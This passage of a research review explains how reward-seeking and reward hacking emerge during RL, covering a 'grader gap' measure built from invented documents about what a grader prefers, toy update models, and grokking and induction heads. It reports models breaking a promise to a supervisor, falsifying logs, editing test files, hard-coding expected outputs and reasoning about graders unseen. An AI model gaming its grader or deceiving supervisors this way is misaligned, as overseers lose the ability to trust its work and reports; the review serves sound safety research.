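1. The researchers pick a choice in programming with no right answer, such as whether to build a list with a one-line comprehension or a for-loop.
2. A language model writes thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. In these, OpenAI's grader gives higher scores to comprehensions, while another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers loops.
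3. They fine-tune one copy of the checkpoint on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They give both copies the same coding tasks and compare how often each writes comprehensions.

The difference is the grader gap. If f is the feature (here, comprehensions), G the grader and D the other party, then

grader gap = rate of f when G prefers f and D prefers not-f − rate of f when G prefers not-f and D prefers f.

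If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its answers and the second in 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A gap of zero means that both parties influence the model equally, and a negative gap means that the other party influences it more.

Planting a single belief isn't enough to measure reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the full paper on the method, describes a preliminary trial with a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership. After reading that EU law preferred comprehensions, the model concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law and wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model that only wants to help users might adopt a style because the grader likes it, reasoning that users probably like it too. Giving the grader and another party opposing preferences removes that explanation. The documents describe only what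 each party prefers, not how AI models behave, so the model has no behaviour to imitate.

The researchers applied this to four checkpoints, from early to late in the capabilities RL of o3. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style features, six pairings of four parties (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU regulation as a control) and two directions. They then ran the copies on 14 coding evaluations and averaged the gaps in log-odds instead of percentage points, because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move. A rise from 90% to 99% is only 9 points, but it multiplies the odds by 11, as much as a rise from 50% to about 92%.

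The average gap grew from the early to the late checkpoint on every pairing that included the grader, but changed comparatively little on pairings without the grader. So o3 had not simply become more responsive to authorities in general. The trend was strong on short Python problems and on a task about keeping a promise, but weaker on two other tests, where some of the grader's gaps were uncertain or shrank slightly.

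Later checkpoints might also be better at absorbing or recalling the documents. The flat pairings are weaker evidence against this than they seem, because if o3 favoured neither users nor the leadership, better recall would leave the gap between them at zero, while it could enlarge an existing preference for the grader. The researchers examined this and several other alternatives separately and concluded that none adequately explained the trend. They estimate a probability close to 1 that the average gap increased for each grader pairing, but this accounts only for uncertainty from sampling answers. All four checkpoints come from one RL run, and another run might show a different trend.

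### From coding style to honesty

The deception experiment from the previous section used this method. OpenAI's leadership always preferred the opposite of what the grader rewarded. In the promise task, the model must tell a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, although it needs the tool to finish. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
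|---|---|---|---|
| Early in capabilities RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in capabilities RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by nearly 70 at the late one. The difference between the copies is a better guide than either rate alone because it largely removes effects that both copies share. At the early checkpoint, for example, both sets of documents pushed promise-breaking well below its level before fine-tuning, probably because they all contained so much about honesty. In Log Falsification, the gap was also small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

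The released o3 wrote almost nothing about oversight in that scenario, so the grader gap there could help decide between the two explanations for the drop. A small gap in the released model would favour the explanation that it had become honest for its own sake, while a large one would suggest that it had merely stopped writing about the grader. However, the published measurements cover only checkpoints from before safety training.

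### Does the grader gap measure what it should?

The researchers tested the measure on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python problems, the measure identified the right party for all three. On the other three evaluations, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version and to the original model's lean towards the grader.

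Redwood Research provided a more independent check with two models that it had trained, without Højmark and colleagues, by RL on coding tasks until they learned to edit the test files. The average grader gap on comprehensions was 86 points for the trained version of gpt-oss-120b, against 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, it was 15 against 2. The larger gap for gpt-oss matches Redwood's own impression that this model took to hacking more strongly.

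So training that teaches a model to hack enlarges the gap. But a growing gap is not enough to conclude that training taught a model to hack, because o3's gap grew while successful hacking in training remained rare. The growth does show that o3's beliefs about the grader came to influence its behaviour more, whether or not it had found anything to exploit.

### Which reward, and what the reasoning was for

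Capabilities RL combines many tasks, each with its own way of scoring answers, and every checkpoint reflects all of them. An increase in reasoning about grading could come from coding problems with hidden tests, where guessing what the tests check helps a model pass. It could also come from tasks in which another model grades written answers, if mentioning the grader happened to accompany better answers. The curves over training could look the same in both cases. Finding the source requires further training runs with some of the rewards removed or changed.

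It is also unclear whether the reasoning was instrumental or a by-product, and the answer may differ between the two behaviours that OpenAI counted. Because o3 wasn't training on alignment tasks, remarking that a scenario looks like an alignment test can't have directly brought it any reward on them. There the remark looks like a by-product carried over from other tasks. The broader habit of asking what a checker will look for may well have helped on the training tasks. OpenAI describes metagaming as broadly useful for getting a high reward, and the model's growing tendency to search its environment for a grader fits that view. But in a survey about its own desire for power, o3 reasoned more and more about oversight while its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it began, which makes the reasoning harder to explain as useful.

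Researchers who study reward-seeking also use "instrumental" in a different sense. They call a reward-seeker instrumental if it wants a good grade in order to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding modification, and terminal if it wants the grade for its own sake. The grader gap doesn't distinguish the two types. A model of either type would follow its beliefs about the grader, and either could have learned to do so because this earned reward during training.

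The most direct evidence on usefulness comes from a different model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports that Anthropic found its Claude Fable 5 increasingly reasoned about graders over training without writing that reasoning down. Anthropic then weakened the model's internal representation of the grader by steering, which means shifting the model's activations while it works. The model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. A behaviour whose removal lowers the reward is instrumental by this report's definition, provided that the steering did not simply make the model worse at everything. Steering with a random shift of the same size would help test for that.

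OpenAI also steered o3, at the last capabilities checkpoint and in the released version, using the difference between activations for "evaluation" and for "deployment". The results were mixed. On some tests, steering in either direction removed misaligned actions, and OpenAI concluded that the contrast between evaluation and deployment was not the right concept for this model. The experiment measured how o3 behaved in test scenarios, so it could not show whether thinking about graders had raised o3's reward in training.

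## Why equally rewarded behaviours appear at different times

OpenAI could tell which stage of training made o3 write more about graders. Knowing the stage doesn't explain how fast the habit grew, or why other behaviours in the same stage grew sooner or later. These differences depend partly on how often the model already showed each behaviour when the stage began, which in reinforcement learning can outweigh a large difference in reward. Behaviours that receive exactly the same reward can appear hundreds of steps apart, and the one with the highest reward can appear last.

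### The update in a toy model

The simplest model of RL has one prompt and a short list of options. The model picks option k with probability p_k and earns an average reward of r_k when it does. Behind each probability is a logit, a score that the model turns into a probability by comparing it with the scores of the other options. If training follows the gradient of the average reward, each logit changes in proportion to

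p_k × (r_k − r̄),

where r̄ is the average reward over everything the model currently does. The term in brackets is the option's advantage. The probability enters because RL learns from the model's own attempts, and an option that the model picks once in a hundred attempts supplies only one in a hundred of the examples.

The research group Geodesic used this model to study how a model's state before RL affects what RL does to it. In one case, a coding agent can solve 80% of its tasks honestly and also has a hack that always passes the tests. The average reward is therefore 1 for hacking, 0.8 for honest work and 0 for failing. If the agent starts out hacking 1% of the time, working honestly 19% of the time and failing the rest, r̄ starts at 0.162.

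| Option | Probability | Average reward | Advantage | Update to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 0.01 | 1 | +0.838 | +0.008 |
| Honest work | 0.19 | 0.8 | +0.638 | +0.121 |
| Failing | 0.80 | 0 | −0.162 | −0.130 |

Hacking has the larger advantage, but honest work gets an update about 14 times as large, so the agent learns the lower-reward behaviour first. This order depends on the starting probabilities. If hacking and honest work had both started at 10%, their updates would have been +0.082 and +0.062, and the agent would have favoured hacking from the beginning.

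In the solution to the equations from the starting point in the table, honest work reaches half of all attempts after about 4 units of time (the unit is arbitrary, so only comparisons matter). Hacking rises slightly above 1%, because it also gains at the expense of failure, and then declines. It is at about 0.6% when honest work reaches 95%, and it keeps falling to roughly 0.1%. Hacking begins to gain on honest work only when failures have become about half as common as hacks. By then almost every attempt is honest, so honest work no longer earns more than the average.

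If failures disappear and hacking is at 0.1%, r̄ is 0.8002. Hacking gets an update of +0.0002 and honest work one of −0.0002. From there, hacking takes about 2,500 units of time to reach half of all attempts. Someone who looked only at the first few hundred units would see honest work rise and hacking fade, and might conclude that the reward favours honesty, although hacking earned more reward throughout.

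Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) proved in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* that with exact updates and unlimited time, the probability of every option with less than the maximum reward goes to zero. Real runs stop long before then, and their updates are estimated from a limited number of rollouts. In a group of 16 rollouts, a hack with a probability of 1% has an 85% chance of not appearing at all, in which case it gets no update of its own. Geodesic simulated this sampling and found that runs from the same starting point could end in very different places. Some runs that would have stayed honest with exact updates happened to sample a hack early and went on to learn it.

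This is a toy model, with one prompt, three options and a separate logit for each. A language model uses the same weights for all its behaviours, so an update that changes one also changes others.

### Two options with the same reward

If options A and B earn the same reward r, they have the same advantage, and only their probabilities make their updates differ. The logarithm of their ratio then changes at the rate

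(p_A − p_B) × (r − r̄).

This is positive whenever A is more likely than B and the model still sometimes does something that earns less than r. The more likely option's lead therefore grows at every moment, as Barzdukas and colleagues and Geodesic both proved.

The gap can become large. Suppose A starts at 10%, B at 5% and failure at 85%, and that A and B both earn 1. The first updates are +0.085 and +0.043. By the time failure is down to 5%, A is at about 86% and B at about 9%, so A's lead has grown from 2:1 to about 10:1, even though the two options were equally rewarded and equally difficult throughout. Even when A and B start level, sampling noise can give one of them an early lead that later updates enlarge.

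The same reasoning applies to anything that doesn't affect the reward, such as a model's tone when completing a task. Geodesic extends it to motives. In its simulation, one motive produces the intended behaviour everywhere, while another produces it only in training. Training amplified whichever motive was more common at the start. The task success curves were identical whichever motive was amplified, so they could not have shown which one it was.

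Barzdukas and colleagues showed the selection of options in a real language model, though in an artificial setup. They used supervised fine-tuning to teach Gemma 3 1B to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters, Alice or Bob, with about equal probability. Alice answers correctly when a question is labelled A and refuses when it is labelled B. Bob does the opposite. The same questions appeared under both labels. The researchers then ran RL only on questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers. The model learned to answer as Alice almost every time. Accuracy on label A rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's 65%, and accuracy on label B fell from 40% to zero.

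Three behaviours rose together in those runs, for different reasons. The reward scored correct answers on label A, so it drove them directly. Starting with "I am Alice" was not itself rewarded but led to the correct answers, so it was instrumental. Refusing questions with label B was a by-product, because training included no such questions. All three would have similar curves because they depended on which character the model chose.

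### Different speeds under one loss

Supervised learning involves no rewards or exploration, but networks trained this way also learn some things sooner than others under a single training signal. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out the timing for deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several weight matrices in turn with no nonlinearity in between. These networks can compute only what a single matrix could, but their learning curves have long plateaus and rapid improvements like those of nonlinear networks.

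Under some simplifying assumptions, such a network learns each regularity in its data separately. Let s be the strength of a regularity, which measures how strongly a pattern in the input goes with a pattern in the output, and let u be how much of it the network has learned so far. Then u grows from a small starting value u₀ towards s at the rate

du/dt = 2u(s − u)/τ,

where τ is larger when the learning rate is smaller. Growth is slow at first because u is small, and slow at the end because little remains to learn. The time to learn half of the regularity is

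t = (τ/2s) × ln((s − u₀)/u₀).

With τ = 1 and u₀ = 0.001, a regularity of strength 3 takes ln(2,999)/6, or about 1.33 units of time, and a regularity of strength 1 takes ln(999)/2, or about 3.45. At time 2, a checkpoint would have nearly all of the stronger regularity and almost none of the weaker one. But the loss drives both, since both reduce the same squared error, and the network will learn both if training continues.

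The starting point matters much less here than in the RL toy model. Cutting u₀ to a tenth delays the weaker regularity only from 3.45 to 4.61 units, because u₀ appears inside a logarithm. In the RL model with failures gone, a hack that starts at 1% takes about 270 units to reach half of all attempts, and one that starts at 0.1% takes about 2,500. Part of the reason for the difference is that supervised data can include things a model never does by itself.

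The formulas are exact only for the linear networks. Saxe and colleagues also trained a three-layer nonlinear network on the same data, which had 32 inputs, each with a thousand features with a tree-like structure. The formula approximated this network's learning curves reasonably well, though they warn that this probably depends on the problem. They used squared error, which is not the loss that language models train on. The result therefore supports the general claim that stronger regularities are learned first, but it can't be used to predict the step at which a language model will learn one.

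### Eight runs with the same bonus

In real training runs, behaviours usually differ in reward as well as in starting rate. Wang and colleagues deliberately built shortcuts into a reward, fixed the reward for them, and dated when they appeared. In their environment, CHERRL, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model is trained on open-ended tasks. One judge model scores each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria. Another checks for one particular shortcut and adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer uses it. They tried four shortcuts on each of two datasets, VerInstruct (following instructions) and HealthBench (medical questions), for eight settings in total.

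| Dataset | Rewarded habit | Odds ratio, first 60 steps | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone: warm closing remarks | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Lexical: a stock closing phrase | 0.91 | 91 |
| VerInstruct | Lexical: favoured words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Format: a three-part structure | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
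| VerInstruct | Tone | not given | none |
| HealthBench | Format | not given | none |

(The paper's summary table appears to label the HealthBench run with onset 460 as lexical. Its more detailed tables all give that run as self-praise and the one with onset 91 as lexical, and the table above follows them.)

All eight settings rewarded the habit directly and by the same amount, but the onsets range from step 68 to step 478, and two habits never took hold. Warm remarks on medical questions had the earliest onset, yet they never spread on instruction-following. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two missing habits were too rare in their domains for the model to find in the time available. That fits the toy model, but they didn't test it by training for longer. They also report only one onset per setting. Onsets vary so much between seeds in other experiments that the gap between steps 68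 and 91 may be due to chance, though a gap of 400 steps is much harder to explain that way.

Wang and colleagues attribute the differences to how each habit relates to success on the task, which they measure with an odds ratio. They use answers from the first 60 steps, before any hacking, and count an answer as successful if the rubric judge scores it above 0.5. For example, if 20% of successful answers contain self-praise (odds of 0.25) and 30% of unsuccessful ones do (odds of 0.43), the ratio is 0.25/0.43, or about 0.58. A ratio above 1 means the habit is more common in successful answers, and a ratio below 1 means it is more common in unsuccessful ones. The self-praise runs have the lowest ratios and the latest onsets.

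An answer's reward is its rubric score plus any bonus, so equal bonuses don't give equal advantages. If answers with self-praise score 0.2 lower on the rubric than other answers, a 0.5 bonus for self-praise gives a net benefit of only 0.3. A habit that tends to occur in good answers has a net benefit larger than its bonus.

The odds ratio doesn't explain all the differences. When the researchers repeated two settings with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, the three-part format on VerInstruct had a higher odds ratio than the closing phrase on HealthBench at both bonus sizes (0.88 against 0.79, and 0.95 against 0.87), but still appeared about 190 steps later. These figures contradict Wang and colleagues' statement that a lower ratio goes with a later onset at every bonus size.

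Difficulty is a better explanation for the format. When asked to use each habit, the untrained model managed the format 66% of the time and the others 95–100%. The format also spread slowly, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers, whatever the size of the bonus, while the other habits gained at least 40 percentage points in the 100 steps after onset.

Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 made the closing phrase appear at step 70 instead of step 133, and the format at step 262 instead of step 316. But these shifts were much smaller than the differences between habits that earned the same bonus.

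### How often a model has to succeed

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how much success a model needs during RL before it learns a new behaviour. They trained small language models from scratch on text puzzles to control what the models had seen before RL. In a typical puzzle, the player must open a locked chest with a key or a hammer. The key usually works, but fails one time in five by bad luck. In about one chest in twenty, the lock has changed and only the hammer works. After two failures with the key, the hammer is more likely to work, so a good player switches.

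The researchers varied how often the pretraining games showed this switch, from 1 in 23 decisions after two failures down to 1 in 23,000. They then ran RL with a reward of 1 for getting out of the room in time. When the switch appeared in 1 in 23 decisions, 21 of 30 runs learned it. When it appeared in 1 in 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs did, although switching would have earned more reward in all of them. In those 90 runs, RL reduced the switch's small initial probability by between a quarter and a half, because it kept rewarding the key.

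Near the boundary, two runs of the same configuration could give opposite results. Across 210 runs with nine rules, such as key and chest or torch and ice wall, 138 runs learned to switch on none of the rules, 53 learned to switch on all nine, and only 19 ended in between.

The researchers could predict success before training by calculating the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt uses the new action and wins. They counted groups because each update compares attempts at a problem with their group's average, so the model learns nothing from a group whose attempts all fail or all succeed. If q is the chance that a single attempt uses the new action and wins, a group of N attempts contains such a win with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N. In a fit to 400 runs, about 35 groups with such a win over the whole run gave the model an even chance of learning the switch, 10 gave one chance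 in ten, and 80 gave nine in ten. The figure of 35 is specific to this puzzle world and training recipe, but across twelve changes to the recipe, this count predicted success better than the number of attempts or problems did.

With extra training, a model could therefore learn a behaviour that had never appeared before. When the training budget was four to eight times larger, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that no run had learned before, close to the 15.1 predicted from the count. Restarting from the base model made learning less likely, because each restart discarded the run's progress towards its first successes. When one budget was split into eight restarts, 3 of 10 seeds learned the switch at least once, compared with 9 of 10 for a single run.

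*Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that when a model's few early successes fall on a small number of mathematical problems, ordinary RL collapses towards them.

The puzzle runs also show why an average rate can mislead. In models that had seen plenty of switching, RL cut hammer use after one failure from 22% to 10% and raised it after two failures from 56% to 77%. The overall rate of hammer use might have changed little.

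### Starting rates and training recipes

How often a model hacks before RL isn't enough to predict when reward hacking will begin, though the toy model and the puzzle might suggest that it is. Deng and colleagues show this with coding runs that covered 33 recipes. They report that Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) had found the starting rate informative.

Hacking and honest success earned the same reward in these runs. Each answer received 0.5 if the code compiled and another 3 if it passed either the real tests or the weaker check that the loophole exposed. Starting rates alone did not determine how soon a model reached a 50% hacking rate. Some models that hacked more at first took substantially longer to reach it, and some that hardly hacked at first found the loophole and were soon using it often.

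With the starting model fixed, changing the recipe moved the onset. A lower learning rate delayed it, and at 3 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 7 × 10⁻⁵ it seems that hacking usually didn't reach 50% before the run ended. (The simulated and real median onsets for that recipe agree exactly, as they would if both were the last step.) More rollouts per problem brought the onset forward. In the puzzle experiment, by contrast, runs with 256 attempts per group learned the switch much less often than runs with 4 or 16. The results differ because the researchers held different things constant. Deng and colleagues kept 16 problems in each step, so more rollouts meant more attempts in total and more chances to find the hack. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues kept the total number of attempts constant, so larger groups meant fewer problems. With 256 attempts per group, a run saw only 400 problems, of which only about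 20 had a changed lock, so it couldn't reach 35 successful groups. Showing each problem eight times raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 10 out of 10.

Deng and colleagues also changed the order of the problems. Putting the easy problems first led to early hacking, possibly because the hard ones then came together later, when few correct answers competed with hacks. To look for safer orders, the researchers built SimHack, a simulator that tracks only the probabilities that the model will solve each problem correctly, hack it, or do something else. After each simulated step, it updates these probabilities from the sampled outcomes, including how an outcome on one problem affects the model's behaviour on others. The researchers estimated the size of these effects from a few real runs.

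SimHack used ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model to predict the median onset for a 4-billion-parameter model, with an average error of 11.3% across eight recipes. Excluding the low learning rate recipe, whose error is zero, the average is 12.9%, about half the error from estimating the onset with five real runs of each recipe. Deng and colleagues then used the simulator to choose four orders of the problems and tested them in real training. Hacking became dominant 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orders. The problems and rewards were the same, so the delay came from the order alone.

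### Habits that accompany success

Some behaviours become common early without increasing reward, because training also reinforces habits that happen to occur in successful answers. In the toy model, the update to a habit is its probability times the difference between the average reward of answers that contain it and the average reward of all answers. If a phrase occurs in 10% of answers, and answers with it succeed 30% of the time compared with 20% for all answers, its update is 0.1 × (0.3 − 0.2) = +0.01, whether it helped the model succeed or merely occurred in the easier cases.

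Once the model succeeds every time, with or without the phrase, both averages are 1 and the update is zero. The reward then neither strengthens nor weakens the phrase, which stays at the level it had already reached.

Researchers call written reasoning that survives in this way vestigial reasoning, by analogy with organs that have lost their function through evolution. Consider a model that must approve or reject loan applications and learn from the reward alone to approve applicants of a certain nationality. At first, answers that mention nationality in the reasoning tend to be right, so training reinforces both the mention and the decision. Later, the model may learn to go straight from the application to the right decision. Mentioning nationality then no longer increases the reward, but it doesn't reduce it either, and the model keeps doing it. When researchers built a task like this and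 stopped the trained model from writing any reasoning, it still made mostly the same decisions.

Whether the reasoning becomes common depends on whether it spreads before the model learns to decide without it. After that, reasoning no longer correlates with success. A penalty on length would probably remove most of the useless text, but it might also push the model to compress its useful reasoning into a form that people can't follow.

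On a plot of training, a habit of this kind looks like a directly driven behaviour because it rises early, at the same time as success, and stays high. Its curve can be steeper than that of a rewarded behaviour that starts from a lower rate. It is uncertain how common this is in large models, since the explanation rests on how the update works and on experiments with simple tasks.

### Strategies that transfer

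A behaviour can also spread faster because practising it on one task strengthens it on others. In one of the puzzle runs, the model never tried the hammer on one of the nine rules during RL, yet its probability of switching tools on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. Reward on the other rules had taught it the general habit of trying the other tool when the first one fails.

The behavioural selection model concerns the same competition between narrow and general strategies. It treats anything inside an AI that leads to actions, such as a desire, a rule of thumb or a way of reasoning, as a cognitive pattern, and predicts that RL will favour patterns whose actions cause training to reinforce them. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* explains that several very different patterns do equally well by this standard. They include the terminal and instrumental reward-seekers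 described earlier, which the post calls fitness-seekers and schemers, and kludges, which are collections of narrower drives that happen to earn reward in training, such as drives to hard-code test cases and flatter users. The post argues that it is important to tell these patterns apart because they can behave the same way in training and very differently afterwards. It also says that the behavioural selection model leaves out how an AI's motivations might change through its own reflection, or through something like cultural evolution among AIs.

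The selection model compares how well patterns fit the reward, and on its own it doesn't predict which will come first. *Physics of RL* adds the missing speeds in a toy model. It divides the rollouts for each training task into those in which the model reasons about how to get reward and those in which it doesn't. If a fraction p of rollouts are reward-seeking, the average reward on a task is

p × a + (1 − p) × b,

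where a is the average reward when the model reasons about reward and b the average when it relies on what the post calls local skill, meaning knowledge of that particular task. The push towards reward-seeking is p(1 − p)(a − b). With p = 0.01, a = 0.6 and b = 0.3, it is about 0.003.

Both a and b improve with practice, in proportion to how often the model uses each approach. The post calls the speed of improvement learnability. At first the local approach gets 99% of the practice. If the model improves at it quickly, b catches up with a, so the push towards reward-seeking vanishes and it stays rare. On a single task, reward-seeking wins only if it starts with a clear lead and local skill improves slowly, or if the model improves at reward-seeking unusually fast.

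Training on more tasks can let reward-seeking spread before local skill has closed the gap. Suppose each task passes on a tenth of its push towards reward-seeking to every other task. With 101 tasks, the push is then 11 times as strong as with one. Local skill gains little from the extra tasks because it is assumed to hardly transfer. In the post's simulations, the rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more varied the tasks had to be before it became dominant, and the relationship was roughly a straight line on log-log axes. If that is right, a general strategy might stay rare in a narrow RL stage and become dominant in a broad one, even if each task's reward stayed the same.

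The predictions of *Physics of RL* are untested. Its author lists several unrealistic assumptions, including that getting better at a task directly doesn't help a model that reasons about reward, and that effects from different tasks add up. A reader commented that the theoretical model ignores how hard each skill is to learn, which might matter if reasoning about reward mostly relies on knowing the task. The author thinks existing large training runs would be too hard to analyse and proposes testing the predictions on small language models built for the purpose.

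Deng and colleagues' runs offer some indirect evidence on transfer. In their environment with visible example tests, code that passed only those tests earned full reward. Among such answers, wrong algorithms that happened to fit the examples were fairly common, and answers that plainly hard-coded the expected outputs were much rarer. In the one-prompt toy model, the more likely of two equally rewarded answers should come to dominate, but in these runs the hard-coded answers did. Transfer is a plausible reason. Copying the expected outputs works on almost any problem with visible examples, while a wrong algorithm that fits the examples of one problem is unlikely to fit those of another. The researchers also used SimHack to find the problems on which hacking most increased hacking elsewhere, and the top three all showed shortcuts or hard-coding. In one of them, the code returned stored answers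 for three particular inputs and zero for everything else.

How well a hack transfers also depends on the model. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit and had more trouble than they expected getting models to hack through RL. They suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry hacking over from one coding problem to another. In their supervised fine-tuning experiments, the GPT-OSS models carried it over much more readily. Deng and colleagues did get Qwen 3 models to hack most of the time, but they gave every problem in an environment the same loophole. With 26 types of exploit, a trick that works on one problem often won't work on the next, so a model has to transfer something more general than the trick.

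## Sudden jumps and delayed appearance

Some behaviours are almost absent for most of a training run and then become common within a few checkpoints. Researchers call this a phase transition, a term from physics, where a tiny change in temperature turns water into steam. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into the internal workings of models, uses the term for cases where a relatively small increase in a model's size or training time produces a qualitative change in its behaviour.

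In pretraining and other supervised learning, the loss has the same form throughout training, so a sudden jump in a behaviour usually doesn't mean that the training signal had just begun to favour it. In the best-studied cases, training had been building the behaviour long before ordinary tests could detect it.

### Induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) follows 34 transformers, the type of network behind most language models, through training. It measures in-context learning, meaning how much a model's predictions improve as it reads further into a passage. The score is the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over many passages. If the loss is 3.0 on the 50th token and 2.6 on the 500th, the score is −0.4. A lower score means the model makes more use of what it has read.

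In every model with more than one layer, most of this ability appeared in a short window early in training, along with a visible bump in the training loss. Induction heads, which copy repeated patterns, formed in the same window.

An induction head depends on another head in an earlier layer. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the model should predict "sat". The earlier head has already marked each token with the token before it, so "sat" is marked as following "cat". At the second "cat", the induction head attends to the token with that mark and makes "sat" more likely as the next token.

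Training text contains repeated names and phrases from the first step, so copying would have reduced the loss all along. A plausible reason for the delay is that the earlier head's marks don't help copying until the later head reads them, and the later head has nothing to read until the marks exist. The gradient on each head is therefore weak while the other is undeveloped, and strengthens as both develop. Deep linear networks have long plateaus for a similar reason.

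*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) supports this account in a small network. The researchers described the network with 19 numbers and found that three of them made up an induction head. When they let only those three change during training, the head formed in much the same way, but slightly sooner. So in that task, the delay wasn't caused by another ability needing to develop first.

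A network may learn a partial solution before the full one. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), a small network had to choose the correct label out of five, two of which appeared in each prompt. It first learned to guess between those two, which lowers the loss from ln 5 (about 1.61) to ln 2 (about 0.69). Then the loss suddenly fell almost to zero and accuracy reached 99.99%, as the induction heads formed.

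Induction heads and in-context learning could appear together but have separate causes, so Olsson and colleagues looked for better evidence that the heads produced in-context learning. They changed the architecture in ways that shifted when induction heads could form, and the improvement in in-context learning shifted too. In small models, removing the heads greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, their evidence is mainly correlational, and they say something else could explain it.

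### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in tables of equations, such as division modulo 97, where the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the network could learn its meaning only from the equations. In one run, the researchers trained the network on half of the table and tested it on the other half.

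The network answered the training equations almost perfectly in under 1,000 steps. It showed hardly any ability on the held-out equations until about step 100,000, and took nearly a million steps to answer them almost perfectly. The researchers named this late generalisation grokking.

The loss was not computed on the held-out equations. It favours both memorising the training equations and learning the rule, because a network can answer the training equations either way. Correct answers to the held-out equations are a by-product of learning the rule.

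When the network generalised in these experiments depended heavily on how much data it had. With 25–30% of a table for training, removing one percentage point raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. If that rate held for five points, the wait would become five to eight times as long. The time needed to learn the training equations stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, helped the network generalise from much less data. So the onset of generalisation can change a lot while the task and the scoring stay the same.

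Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and removed it from tasks like those of Power and colleagues. They plotted training and test loss against the overall size of the weights. The training loss is typically L-shaped, high for small weights and low for all larger ones, while the test loss is U-shaped, low only in the middle. A network whose weights start too large can therefore fit its training data early but generalise only once its weights have shrunk to the middle range.

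To find out what happens during the wait, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the full algorithm that small transformers learn for modular addition. The networks treat each number as an angle on a circle, so that adding two numbers means adding two angles. With modulus p and w = 2πk/p for some whole number k, they can use identities such as

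cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).

Once a + b passes p, the angle has gone round the circle k times and the answer starts again, as modular addition requires.

Because the researchers knew the algorithm, they could measure how much of it each checkpoint contained. They divided training into memorisation, when the network memorised the training equations; circuit formation, when it gradually strengthened the circular algorithm; and cleanup, when it removed the memorised answers. Much of the algorithm developed before accuracy on held-out equations noticeably improved.

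### Hidden progress on parity problems

A progress measure is an underlying quantity that changes smoothly while visible behaviour jumps. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) traces the idea to *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak and colleagues, 2022), which studied a problem where partial knowledge appears useless.

The input is a string of n random bits. The correct output depends on whether the number of ones among k particular bits is odd or even, and the network has to learn which k bits matter. With 30 bits, three of which matter, there are 4,060 possible sets of three. A network that has found two of the three still gets half its answers wrong, because the third bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

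Barak and colleagues found that a variety of networks learned such parities, with error curves that stayed flat and then dropped abruptly. They showed mathematically that training makes gradual progress during the flat period rather than searching at random for the right set of bits. The average gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the weights, already differs slightly between the bits that matter and the others. Each step strengthens the right connections a little, but the loss and error rate stay flat until those connections are strong enough to produce correct answers.

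The training signal can therefore act on a behaviour at a steady rate for thousands of steps before the behaviour appears, so a late onset doesn't show that the signal began to act late or that something else caused it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes from this that testing an intermediate checkpoint offers limited assurance about the final model's safety.

Progress measures can reveal the early part of the process, but it helps to know what the model will eventually learn. Nanda and colleagues had to reverse-engineer the learned algorithm before they could define their measures. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, sets the higher standard that a theory should predict both when the jump happens and the hidden curve before it.

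Tracing only the finished model's parts back through training can also miss parts that did not last. When Xu searched for induction heads separately at each checkpoint of three models, the earliest induction heads and those at the end of training overlapped by only about a third. Some strong early heads lost the function, and other heads took it up later.

### Is the jump in the model or in the score?

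Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. They compared models of different sizes, but we can also ask whether an ability can be predicted this way from earlier checkpoints of one model.

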